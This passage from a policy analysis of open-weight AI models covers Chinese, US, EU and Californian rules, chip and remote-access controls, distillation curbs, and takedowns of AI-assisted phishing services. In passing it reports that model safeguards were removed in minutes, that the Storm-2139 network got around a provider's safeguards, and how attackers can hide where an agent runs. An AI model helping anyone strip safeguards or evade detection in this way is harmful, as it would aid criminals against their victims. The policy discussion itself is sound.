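These conditions select different models. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per active parameter per token of text. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so it would reach 10^26 operations only after about 160 trillion tokens:

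$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.6 \times 10^{14}) \approx 10^{26}$$

That is a lot of text, and Kimi K3 may well be below the computing limit. But it is clearly above the size limit, as is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit, but Rong counts it among the top ten.

GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October, but at 700 billion parameters it is too small for the size criterion to cover. Whether the ranking criterion covers such a model depends on which test the ministries use, since a model can rank among the best at hacking but lower in general ability.

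Regardless of model size, the draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". *What is the “China AI ban” about?* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, presents these as national security rules about data.

#### Agents and cyber tools

For agents, the draft measures what the system can do. According to Rong, the technology needs a licence if it meets any one of three sets of conditions:

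| Ability | Minimum scale | Minimum performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps | 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the steps |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents working at once | At most twice the time a single agent takes, with 85% consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 outside tools | 90% accuracy in choosing tools and 90% success when combining three or more |

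An agent that reaches a high level of performance moves from the restricted list to the banned list if its developer built it mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

These limits are hard to apply to open-weight agents because much of an agent's performance comes from its harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. A user abroad can download a model and build a harness that runs 60 copies of it at once. The exporter has then sent only the model out of China, not the harness that would have crossed the threshold.

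The draft also bans exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restricts AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The ministry's spokesperson warned that such tools could endanger national security and "the common security of humanity" if non-state groups or malicious organisations obtained them. But EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3's weights were already available for download when the ministries made the proposal. A general model that finds vulnerabilities does much the same job as a specialised tool, and the spokesperson did not explain when such a model would count as one.

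#### Easier terms for publishing than for selling

The proposed licence for restricted technology has a large exception for open-weight releases. The rules do not cover technology that is already public, whether through an open release or an academic paper. A spokesperson promised automatic licences for future open releases of AI technology, which would let companies export almost as soon as they file.

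The spokesperson also said the rules do not cover serving foreign customers from a restricted model through an API (the connection that programs use), an app or a website. Customers send requests to the company's server, so the technology itself does not leave China. Small versions that run on a customer's own device are also outside the rules.

But installing a restricted model on machines abroad does count as an export. A company can get an automatic licence if the risk is fairly easy to control, for example because it runs the model on its own overseas cloud. A Chinese developer that wanted to install an unpublished model on a German bank's server would probably need an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse. If the developer published the weights instead, it would qualify for an automatic licence, and the bank could download them.

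This makes more sense as protection for Chinese industry than as a way to keep dangerous models from criminals, who can use the public download and would never sign a contract. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said the list would help stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. A rule on foreign buyers directly addresses such sales, whereas a public release gives no single rival exclusive control.

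#### What has happened since

A week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The English headline, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), suggests an official decision, but the Chinese post mentions only that they registered. The post didn't name the models, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment.

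Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the registration duty had taken effect. The model has far more than 2 trillion parameters, so in practice the duty did not keep one of the strongest open-weight models off the internet.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The announcement set no date for the final list, and the registration duty applies until that list takes effect. According to Yuyuan Tantian's post, companies now mainly want to know whether they will get clearer instructions on how to comply.

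Even if the final list keeps every exception, the government will hear about a sensitive release before it happens. It could then informally ask the developer to wait, or replace the automatic licence with a real review. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is leaving the supply open while making clear that it can close it.

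### American law and published weights

American export rules contain a broader exception for published technology and software, meaning anything the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on, such as files posted on an open website. A developer may need a licence to send controlled technology to one foreign laboratory, but the rules stop applying to the same files once it posts them publicly.

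The exception is meant to keep export controls away from ordinary science, where researchers publish their results so that others can use them. A second reason for it is that controlling information everyone already has would achieve little. Neither reason is enough to decide what to do about a powerful model just before its release, when nobody outside the company has it.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department proposed to control the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies had produced with American chips. It exempted open-weight models because officials judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, and two months later its AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish open-weight models.

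The exception for published technology has limits. In 2020 the Commerce Department kept control over computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even if someone posts them online. The government could try a similar rule for the weights of models above a certain level of ability. It would have to define that level and would probably face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as a form of expression. Weights are harder for a person to read than source code, and the ruling did not concern them, so a court could decide either way.

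#### Threats after Kimi K3

Kimi K3's release on 16 July 2026 reopened a debate in Washington over restricting open-weight models the way the government already restricts advanced chips, according to *China* (2026), a briefing from the risk consultancy AKE. AKE also reports that independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among all model families on several general indexes.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, as Trivium China, a policy research firm, discussed that month. His complaint was about distillation, not the danger of publishing weights. People in Washington also discussed the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology.

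Neither measure would remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to obtain American chips and software, which could slow the development of its next model. The listing alone wouldn't forbid Americans to download what Moonshot has published.

Financial sanctions could go further, because they can prohibit Americans from doing business with a company. Sanctions on Moonshot would stop American customers from paying for its hosted service. They could also make it illegal to sign the agreement with Moonshot that Kimi K3's licence requires of some hosting companies. But a person who already has a private copy pays Moonshot nothing and doesn't have to sign an agreement. The main American sanctions statute also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and Moonshot's users would probably argue that downloaded weights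 qualify.

Both threats could still deter a future release. A developer that needs American chips, customers or investors may decide not to risk losing them by publishing. But the threats work only while the developer depends on them, and they could backfire by pushing the company towards Chinese chips and customers that the US government can't influence.

### Duties in the European Union and California

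The European Union and California allow developers to publish weights but require them to meet certain duties before they do. Both decide which models need the most attention based on how much computing was used to train them.

The EU's AI Act excuses most open-weight developers from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, provided the licence is genuinely open. The developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Chinese and Californian figures. By the rule of thumb above, Kimi K3 would pass that level after training on 16 trillion tokens.

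The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce any serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though such an order can't affect copies people have already downloaded.

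The law does little about people who change a model after release. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that means more than 3 × 10^24. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computing than that. The Financial Times removed Llama 3.3's in under ten minutes. Someone who does this may be breaking other laws but doesn't take on the original developer's duties.

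California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so it treats publishing weights much like launching a hosted service. A covered developer must publish basic information about a new model before or at release, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

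SB 53 gives California no power to veto a release. It relies on the developer's reputation, protection for employees who report dangers, and fines if the developer breaks its own published plan. The law's reporting requirement will probably produce less information about open-weight models than about closed ones, because developers can't see what happens when people run a model on their own machines.

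| Rule | Models it singles out | What the developer must do before publishing | Power to stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's registration duty, in force | Technologies on the draft list | Register | Announcement No. 48 mentions none |
| China's draft list | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten; also some agents, cyber tools and training data | Get a licence, which is automatic for open releases of restricted technology | Yes, for banned technology |
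| US export rules | None, once the weights are public | Nothing | None specific to open weights |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify, test and reduce risks | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish information, and for large companies a safety plan | No |

Thresholds based on computing power are easy to check before release, but they measure danger only indirectly. Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks, yet it may fall below SB 53's threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly dangerous models. China's top-ten condition avoids that problem, but if many models improve at once, the eleventh may be more dangerous than last year's best.

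### The dispute over a ban

"Banning open weights" can mean that a government forbids its own developers to publish weights, or that it forbids its residents to use models that foreign developers have published. A ban on publishing, if it works, keeps the weights from everyone, including criminals, while a ban on use mostly affects people who obey the law.

In July, Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, published an argument against banning foreign open-weight models. Such models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and are good at cybersecurity work. One company used a self-hosted model against an attacker and did in hours what would normally have taken days, without sharing its sensitive data. A ban would have denied the company the model, while the attacker could have kept using a private copy.

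The ban would also affect many ordinary users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, in one week, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a popular marketplace for AI models, all came from Chinese companies. Some of those users could switch to American models, but at a higher price, and many live outside the United States, where an American ban might not apply.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues for regulating conduct instead. On this view, breaking into a network should be a crime whatever software the intruder uses, and the law should not restrict a hospital or a student using the same model. Regulators would not have to predict which models are dangerous, and the approach already fits most criminal law. But conduct rules usually take effect only after someone has been harmed, and the police have to find the offender. The approach is therefore weakest against the self-hosted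 and offshore agents that make open weights controversial. It works better against frauds that leave a trail of payments than against an attack that could kill many people before anyone investigates.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to test powerful models whether their weights are open or closed. Anthropic competes with the developers of open-weight models, so it would benefit if the tests slowed them down. Still, it is reasonable to look at what a model can do before asking how the developer will distribute it, because a closed model can also be dangerous if someone steals it or gets past its filters.

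The same test would burden open-weight developers more than developers of hosted models. If a hosted model fails, its developer can restrict access to it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An open-weight developer would have to remove the ability that made the model fail or keep the weights private. Governments can fairly ask for more proof of safety before an irreversible release, but they should then expect fewer strong open-weight models, including ones that defenders would have used.

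Yuyuan Tantian's post makes the best argument against restricting weights on safety grounds. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer. Once the weights are public, universities, small companies and foreign governments can look for problems and build tools to fix them, instead of trusting the developer. The account has an interest in defending Chinese policy, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The argument supports giving outsiders the weights for testing, but doesn't settle whether everyone else should get them at the same time.

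#### Releasing a model in stages

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes tiered release, a compromise between publishing the weights at once and never publishing them. A developer might first offer the model as a hosted service, then give the weights to a few trusted institutions, and publish them only if nothing alarming happens. The release of more dangerous models could stop at an earlier stage.

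A test period, such as the twelve days K3.1 Pro spent as a hosted model, protects people only if a bad result can cancel publication of the weights, but Moonshot had set the publication date in advance.

The riskiest stage is the one in which some outsiders hold the weights. A hosted user receives only answers, but a researcher with the weights can leak the entire model, as happened with LLaMA. Even careful institutions add up to a large risk. If 100 of them hold copies and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

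$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

With ten institutions, it is just under 10 per cent. A developer that wants to be able to change its mind should therefore share the weights with very few people, or let outside testers work on its own machines.

Tiered release also has to account for competitors. If another company publishes an equally capable model while a developer is still at the second stage, a government could let the developer move to the next stage ahead of schedule.

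### Whether one permissive state defeats the rest

A self-hosting user can choose from models published anywhere in the world. If $C_i$ is the ability of the best model that developers in country $i$ have published, the ability available to that user is

$$C = \max_i C_i$$

A country that stops its developers from publishing weights lowers this maximum only if those developers have the best open-weight model, and then only to the level of the next best. A strict country therefore gets little protection if a permissive country has stronger developers.

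Raschka's December measurements show that the effect would depend on which country's developers stopped publishing. At the start of the month, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was almost six months behind. An American ban on publishing weights would not have changed the three-month gap, because K3.1 Pro would still have been available. If instead no Chinese developer had published a model as strong as Ergo, the gap would have widened by about twelve weeks. Defenders could use that time, but the figures measure general ability, and the gap in hacking ability may be different.

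One permissive state can therefore undo the others' controls, but only if it has a developer able to train a leading model, and very few countries have one. Training takes many chips, a lot of money and skilled staff, which a company can't easily move to a small country with looser rules. States can also obstruct the move, as China did when it blocked Manus's sale to Meta. A small state can more easily host copies of a model that someone else has already published, but by then controls on publication have failed.

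For now, the United States and China could together control most of the supply of open-weight models if both wanted to. China has strong reasons to keep publishing. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, explains that open weights partly make up for China's shortage of advanced chips, because developers around the world improve Chinese models for free. Publication can also help Chinese chipmakers by weakening the dominance of Nvidia's software. These advantages may not last, and Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, warns that the Chinese government's support for open weights isn't guaranteed.

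Beijing also has reasons to be careful. Criminals can use a Chinese model against Chinese companies and ministries, and the Ministry of Commerce cited attacks on such systems when it explained its draft. Before the announcement, the ministry had reportedly discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Trivium China, the government is trying to balance competitive models, security risks and its ability to stay in control. A narrow agreement with Washington on testing models for serious hacking or biological ability seems more plausible than a shared ban on open weights, which would hurt China much more than the United States.

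Even an effective agreement would mainly delay the publication of more capable models. Developers outside the agreement would keep improving, and the computing needed to reach a given level of capability would keep falling, until one of them could train and publish a model similar to those withheld. Models released before the agreement would also remain available, and users could keep improving them with fine-tuning and better tools.

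## Control through chips, hosting and law enforcement, at home and offshore

Suppose a gang wants to use GLM-5.3 to break into companies. It has to download the weights, find chips powerful enough to run them, and avoid the police afterwards. Governments can intervene at each stage, but only through someone who supplies the gang or has authority where it operates. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The most promising is the supply of chips for training. Restricting that supply now is too late to affect GLM-5.3, but it may affect which models the gang can download next year.

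### Chips for training the next model

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send such chips to a Chinese-headquartered company's sites in other countries. The Commerce Department reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips lawfully and rent them over the internet to a developer in Beijing. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

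A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It is meant to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting computing in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Anyone who sends advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

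Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{chips}$$

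Cornelißen gives a similar figure of about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need about a year to train a model with 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold can therefore run and fine-tune models but can't train a leading model from scratch in a useful time.

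The rule also counts data centres together if they are linked and work as one. A company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, but these would be much more useful for answering customers' requests than for training a model, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly.

Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". American officials can't switch off the machines in a Malaysian data centre, but the threat works as long as the data centre wants to buy more American chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Secretary had decided that chips sent to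 these countries were more likely than usual to end up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Enforcement depends on knowing who the real customer is. Exporters and data centres must check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a customer can hide behind an intermediary. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor on Alibaba's behalf.

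#### Curbs on distillation

Closed developers are also trying to stop competitors from distilling their models, which means training other models on their answers. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, often sent from many accounts, so developers can look for accounts that behave alike and ban them. They can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer alone. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

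These are access controls, so each company can apply them only to its own models. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work, and that the company had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Nobody can apply such safeguards to an open-weight model running on another developer's own chips.

People also disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, as saying that Kimi K3's performance can't "be explained away by distillation". Lambert also thinks its effect is overstated. Both may be right even if the new safeguards caused real delays, because distillation can save a developer months of work without being the main reason its model is good.

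#### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and then aimed for the end of the year. One of Reuters' sources said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing, which would put Kimi K4's release around the middle of 2027.

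All of this comes from unnamed insiders, who spoke a week after the rule took effect and long before the deadline for existing customers. The date for Kimi K4 also assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule still allows computing below the threshold or with a licence. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers and is trying to rent more chips in Europe, although the licence requirement applies there too. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion, so better methods may make up for some of the missing chips.

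If the delays happen, defenders will get more time before the next large Chinese models arrive. How much more depends on other developers, because the rule doesn't stop companies outside the embargoed countries from training open-weight models. Amazon released Ergo less than two weeks after the rule took effect.

The rule also does not affect anyone who already has GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. A chip shortage limits a developer's own hosted service long before it affects people with private copies. In July, a shortage made Moonshot pause new Kimi K3 subscriptions, but it no longer mattered to people with their own chips once Moonshot published the weights a week later.

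The rule could even make self-hosting slightly cheaper, because chips that Chinese developers can't rent are available to everyone else. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent in November, to $7.19. The fall may have other causes.

### Taking models off download sites

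Most people get weights from a few websites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. A site can delete a model, restrict it to approved users or close the account that uploaded it.

Removing GPT-4chan from Hugging Face made people who had never heard of the model less likely to come across it, but anyone who wanted it could still get it. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, trained the model on posts from an abusive internet forum and uploaded it in 2022. Hugging Face shut off downloads within days. Users then shared the model as a torrent, which passes files directly between people's computers without a central server, and the instructions for a popular program for running models included directions for finding it.

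Sites can automatically block exact copies of a deleted file by computing a short code, called a hash, from each upload and comparing it with the hashes of banned files. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and so does compressing the model to run on a smaller machine. Since people routinely compress and republish modified models, a site that wants to keep a model out also has to search for modified versions, which may have new names and different owners.

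Removing a model from hosting sites is a bigger obstacle to getting a copy when the model is very large. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes about 35 hours to download over an ordinary 100-megabit connection, and few volunteers can afford to supply a file that large to thousands of people. An 18-gigabyte model that runs on a laptop takes 24 minutes to download and fits on a cheap memory stick.

Governments can put pressure on sites that host models, because the companies that run them have offices and bank accounts. Politicians in Washington have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Liability would probably persuade American sites to delete the Chinese models, but sites in China, such as Alibaba's ModelScope,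 could keep offering them. A hospital following its lawyers' advice would stop using the models, while a criminal gang would download them from ModelScope or use a copy it already had.

### What a data centre knows about its customers

GLM-5.3 needs a server with eight H100 chips, which few gangs own, so the gang may have to rent one. The data centre could then identify its customer, if it chose to or the law required it.

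American rules on customer identity are mostly aimed at China rather than crime. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the Commerce Department reviews licences for some chips going to China. An exporter must now list any planned cloud customers who are in China, Russia, Iran or one of five other places, or who have a parent company there. It must also verify the buyer's customer checks, physical security and limits on moving model weights, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Because these conditions are attached to export licences, they place no duty on an American data centre that rents chips to a foreign fraudster.

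The November rule doesn't cover that customer either. Eight H100s score about 126,000 on the government's scale, roughly 1 per cent of the threshold, and the rule applies only to customers with headquarters or a parent company in an embargoed country or Macau.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader duty for American cloud companies, which would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. They would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without completing the rule, and President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025. The cloud bill of June 2026 would leave reports of misuse voluntary.

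Identity checks of this kind would make the gang's work harder, but criminals can pay with stolen cards, recruit someone else to open the account, or break into a server that another customer has rented. Banks have been strictly required to identify customers for decades and still open accounts for money launderers. The checks would help most after an attack, when police who trace it to a rented server could get more than an invented name.

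#### Whether the data centre can tell what a model is doing

A data centre's operator can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much data goes in and out. The operator can often use this to tell training from ordinary use, because training keeps many chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange large amounts of data. But an agent planning an extortion looks much like one answering customers' questions, because both produce short bursts of computing and a stream of text that is usually encrypted in transit.

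The data centre's operator could learn more by reading the memory of its machines, but hospitals and banks would object with good reason. Some newer chips, including the H100, also offer "confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's work so that even the machine's owner can't read it, whether it contains patients' records or criminals' prompts.

A data centre may learn more about an agent from complaints than from monitoring. If the agent scans thousands of company networks from a rented server, the victims' security staff can report its internet address to the data centre, which can switch the machine off. A careful operator avoids this by keeping the model on one server and sending the attack through others, so the data centre with the expensive chips receives no complaints.

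#### Checking where chips are

A government that restricts chips by country needs to know whether they have stayed where the exporter sent them. A chip can help by answering a coded signal from a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if a reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2}\ \text{km}$$

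A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Several servers in different places can therefore narrow down where it is.

Nvidia built software of this kind in 2025 but made it optional, so smugglers can leave it off. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for export-controlled chips. The rules of January and November 2026 instead work mainly through licences and customer checks. Concern about smuggling has still grown. Johnson mentions reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

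Location checks could help enforce the limits on training, but they would do little to stop the gang. A chip in Frankfurt running a modified GLM-5.3 would pass the check because it is in its declared location. Some researchers want chips that can also prove which software they are running, which is similar to the certified agents that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested. Such a chip could block weights that aren't on an approved list. But every company that fine-tunes a model for its own work produces new weights, so someone would have to approve thousands of harmless versions to keep out the harmful ones.

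#### Models that run on a laptop

None of these controls covers a small model running on a computer the user already owns. Millions of people have bought laptops that can run one, for games, video editing or office work. The user needs no rental contract or licence, and the power use doesn't appear in any data centre's records. Even strict location checks on every data-centre chip in the world would miss an agent using such a model, because it doesn't run on those chips.

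To restrict ordinary laptops and gaming cards as well, a government would have to monitor much of the population to find a few offenders, and it would still miss the machines people already have. Chip controls are therefore useful against the most capable agents, which need scarce hardware, but do little against the weaker ones that suit ordinary fraud.

### When the server or the operator is abroad

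If the police trace an attack to a server in another country, they can't seize it themselves. They usually need mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one state gathers evidence for another. A German prosecutor, for example, sends a request to the other state's justice ministry. Officials there check that it meets the treaty and their own law, which often require the act to be a crime in both countries. They then get an order from a local court, serve it on the hosting company, and send the records back through the same channel.

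A panel appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that requests to the United States for data took an average of about ten months, but a customer can wipe a rented server in minutes. Members of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, can ask each other to preserve data for at least 60 days while a request is processed. Russia and China haven't joined. If the hosting company's country refuses a request or doesn't reply, the procedure ends.

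Extradition, which brings a suspect to another country for trial, requires the cooperation of the state where the suspect is. It can be fairly quick between friendly states. Uren describes a 19-year-old suspected member of the hacking group Scattered Spider, whom Finnish authorities detained in April 2026 and sent to the United States in late June. The laws of Russia and China forbid extraditing their citizens, so foreign investigators have to hope for a local prosecution or wait for the suspect to travel abroad.

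Sanctions don't need the agreement of the country where a hosting company operates, but they work only through people who obey them. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that they said had supplied servers to the ransomware gang LockBit. Russian banks and suppliers can still deal with a sanctioned company, though Western ones can't. Dutch police did more immediate damage that month by taking 127 of the company's servers offline, which they could do because the servers were in Amsterdam. A sanctioned host may also come back under another name. The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian host Aeza in July 2025, and four months later it sanctioned a British-registered company that it described as a front for Aeza.

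#### Four takedowns in 2026

Four operations against criminal services in 2026 show what investigators can do with and without another state's help. Each service sold tools for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or account access), but only one, EvilTokens, was built around AI.

| Service | What investigators and companies took | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| W3LL, April | The website that sold the kit | The alleged developer, in Indonesia |
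| Outsider, June | Main servers, online shop, about $100,000 and thousands of domains | None reported |
| Kratos, July | More than 200 servers | The developer, in Indonesia |
| EvilTokens, September | 50 websites, and 150 other domains disabled | Two alleged operators, in Britain |

The best example of cooperation is the case against Kratos, a phishing kit that stole Microsoft 365 passwords. *Les autorités allemandes font tomber Kratos* (Claessens, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,800 criminal customers and ran about 15,000 campaigns a month. Teiss' *German and U.S. authorities dismantle Kratos phishing kit, arrest developer in Indonesia* reports victims in more than 30 countries. Prosecutors in Frankfurt and Germany's federal police led the investigation, with American support. According to Trend Micro, the German police received their first information in 2025, so the case took at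 least half a year. German and American authorities could shut down the servers, but only Indonesia could arrest the developer. Indonesia had made a similar arrest for the FBI three months earlier in the W3LL case, which SOFX's *FBI and Indonesian Police Topple $500 Phishing Empire by Arresting Its Mastermind* calls the two countries' first joint action against a phishing kit developer.

The operation against Outsider had no such partner. Dutch IT Channel's *Offline gehaalde phishingdienst veroorzaakte miljarden dollars schade* describes Outsider as a Chinese service, active since 2023. Google sued its operators, and the FBI seized what it could reach from the United States, including domains that the group had registered through American companies. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Group-IB found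 more than 700 new phishing domains within a month. Group-IB had earlier linked more than 10,000 domains to the service. If those came from the six months that it had been tracking Outsider, the monthly number fell by more than half. So the seizures did damage the service, but customers who already had the kit kept using it, much as people can keep using a model they have downloaded.

The arrest may explain why Kratos and Outsider fared differently, but two cases can't prove it, and Kratos's customers may yet regroup. Both are also easier targets than a self-hosted agent. Kratos had hundreds of servers and more than a thousand customers, any of whom might make a mistake or talk to the police. A gang that runs one agent for its own use has no customers and does not advertise.

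#### EvilTokens and Storm-2139

EvilTokens is a closer comparison because it used AI for much of the criminal's work. Customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month for tools that broke into email accounts, searched the messages for people who approve payments, and recommended whom to impersonate. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes in over 10,000 organisations within months of its launch in February 2026, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026).

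Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security organisation for the health sector, sued in an American court and got permission to take over the service's websites. Microsoft went to the Metropolitan Police in August, and officers arrested two men in September. Both were released on bail while the investigation continued. The case moved quickly because the suspects were in Britain and the service relied on companies willing to help.

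EvilTokens used several AI models, and Microsoft called OpenAI an important partner in the operation against it. If its operators had used only a self-hosted model, OpenAI would have had no accounts to examine. Microsoft could still have found the websites and the sales channel on Telegram, a messaging service, and followed the payments. Self-hosting hides a criminal's prompts, but a criminal who sells a service must still be visible to customers, and police can pose as customers.

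Microsoft's earlier case against a network it calls Storm-2139 depended more on hosting. Members of the network used stolen customer credentials to reach AI models on Microsoft's servers, got around the safeguards and sold access to others. Microsoft could see the misuse in its own systems. In February 2025 it named four suspected developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It could cut all four off from its servers at once, but arresting them would take the cooperation of four governments, and Iran is very unlikely to help. If the network had run an open-weight model on a server in Iran, Microsoft would have had no records of the misuse and no access to cut off.

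### Where the agent meets other people's systems

An agent that runs entirely out of sight still needs other companies' services, such as an email account to send a false invoice, a bank or cryptocurrency exchange to collect the money, and often a website that looks like the victim's bank. Those companies can act without knowing which model is behind the fraud. Microsoft worked against EvilTokens with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind ‘EvilTokens’* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Coinbase and Microsoft announced the takedown jointly.

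Potential victims can also protect their own systems. EvilTokens often got in through a login method meant for printers and smart televisions, in which a person types a short code on another device to approve access. A company can block that attack by turning this method off for staff who don't need it. This works wherever the agent runs, even on a laptop with no provider.

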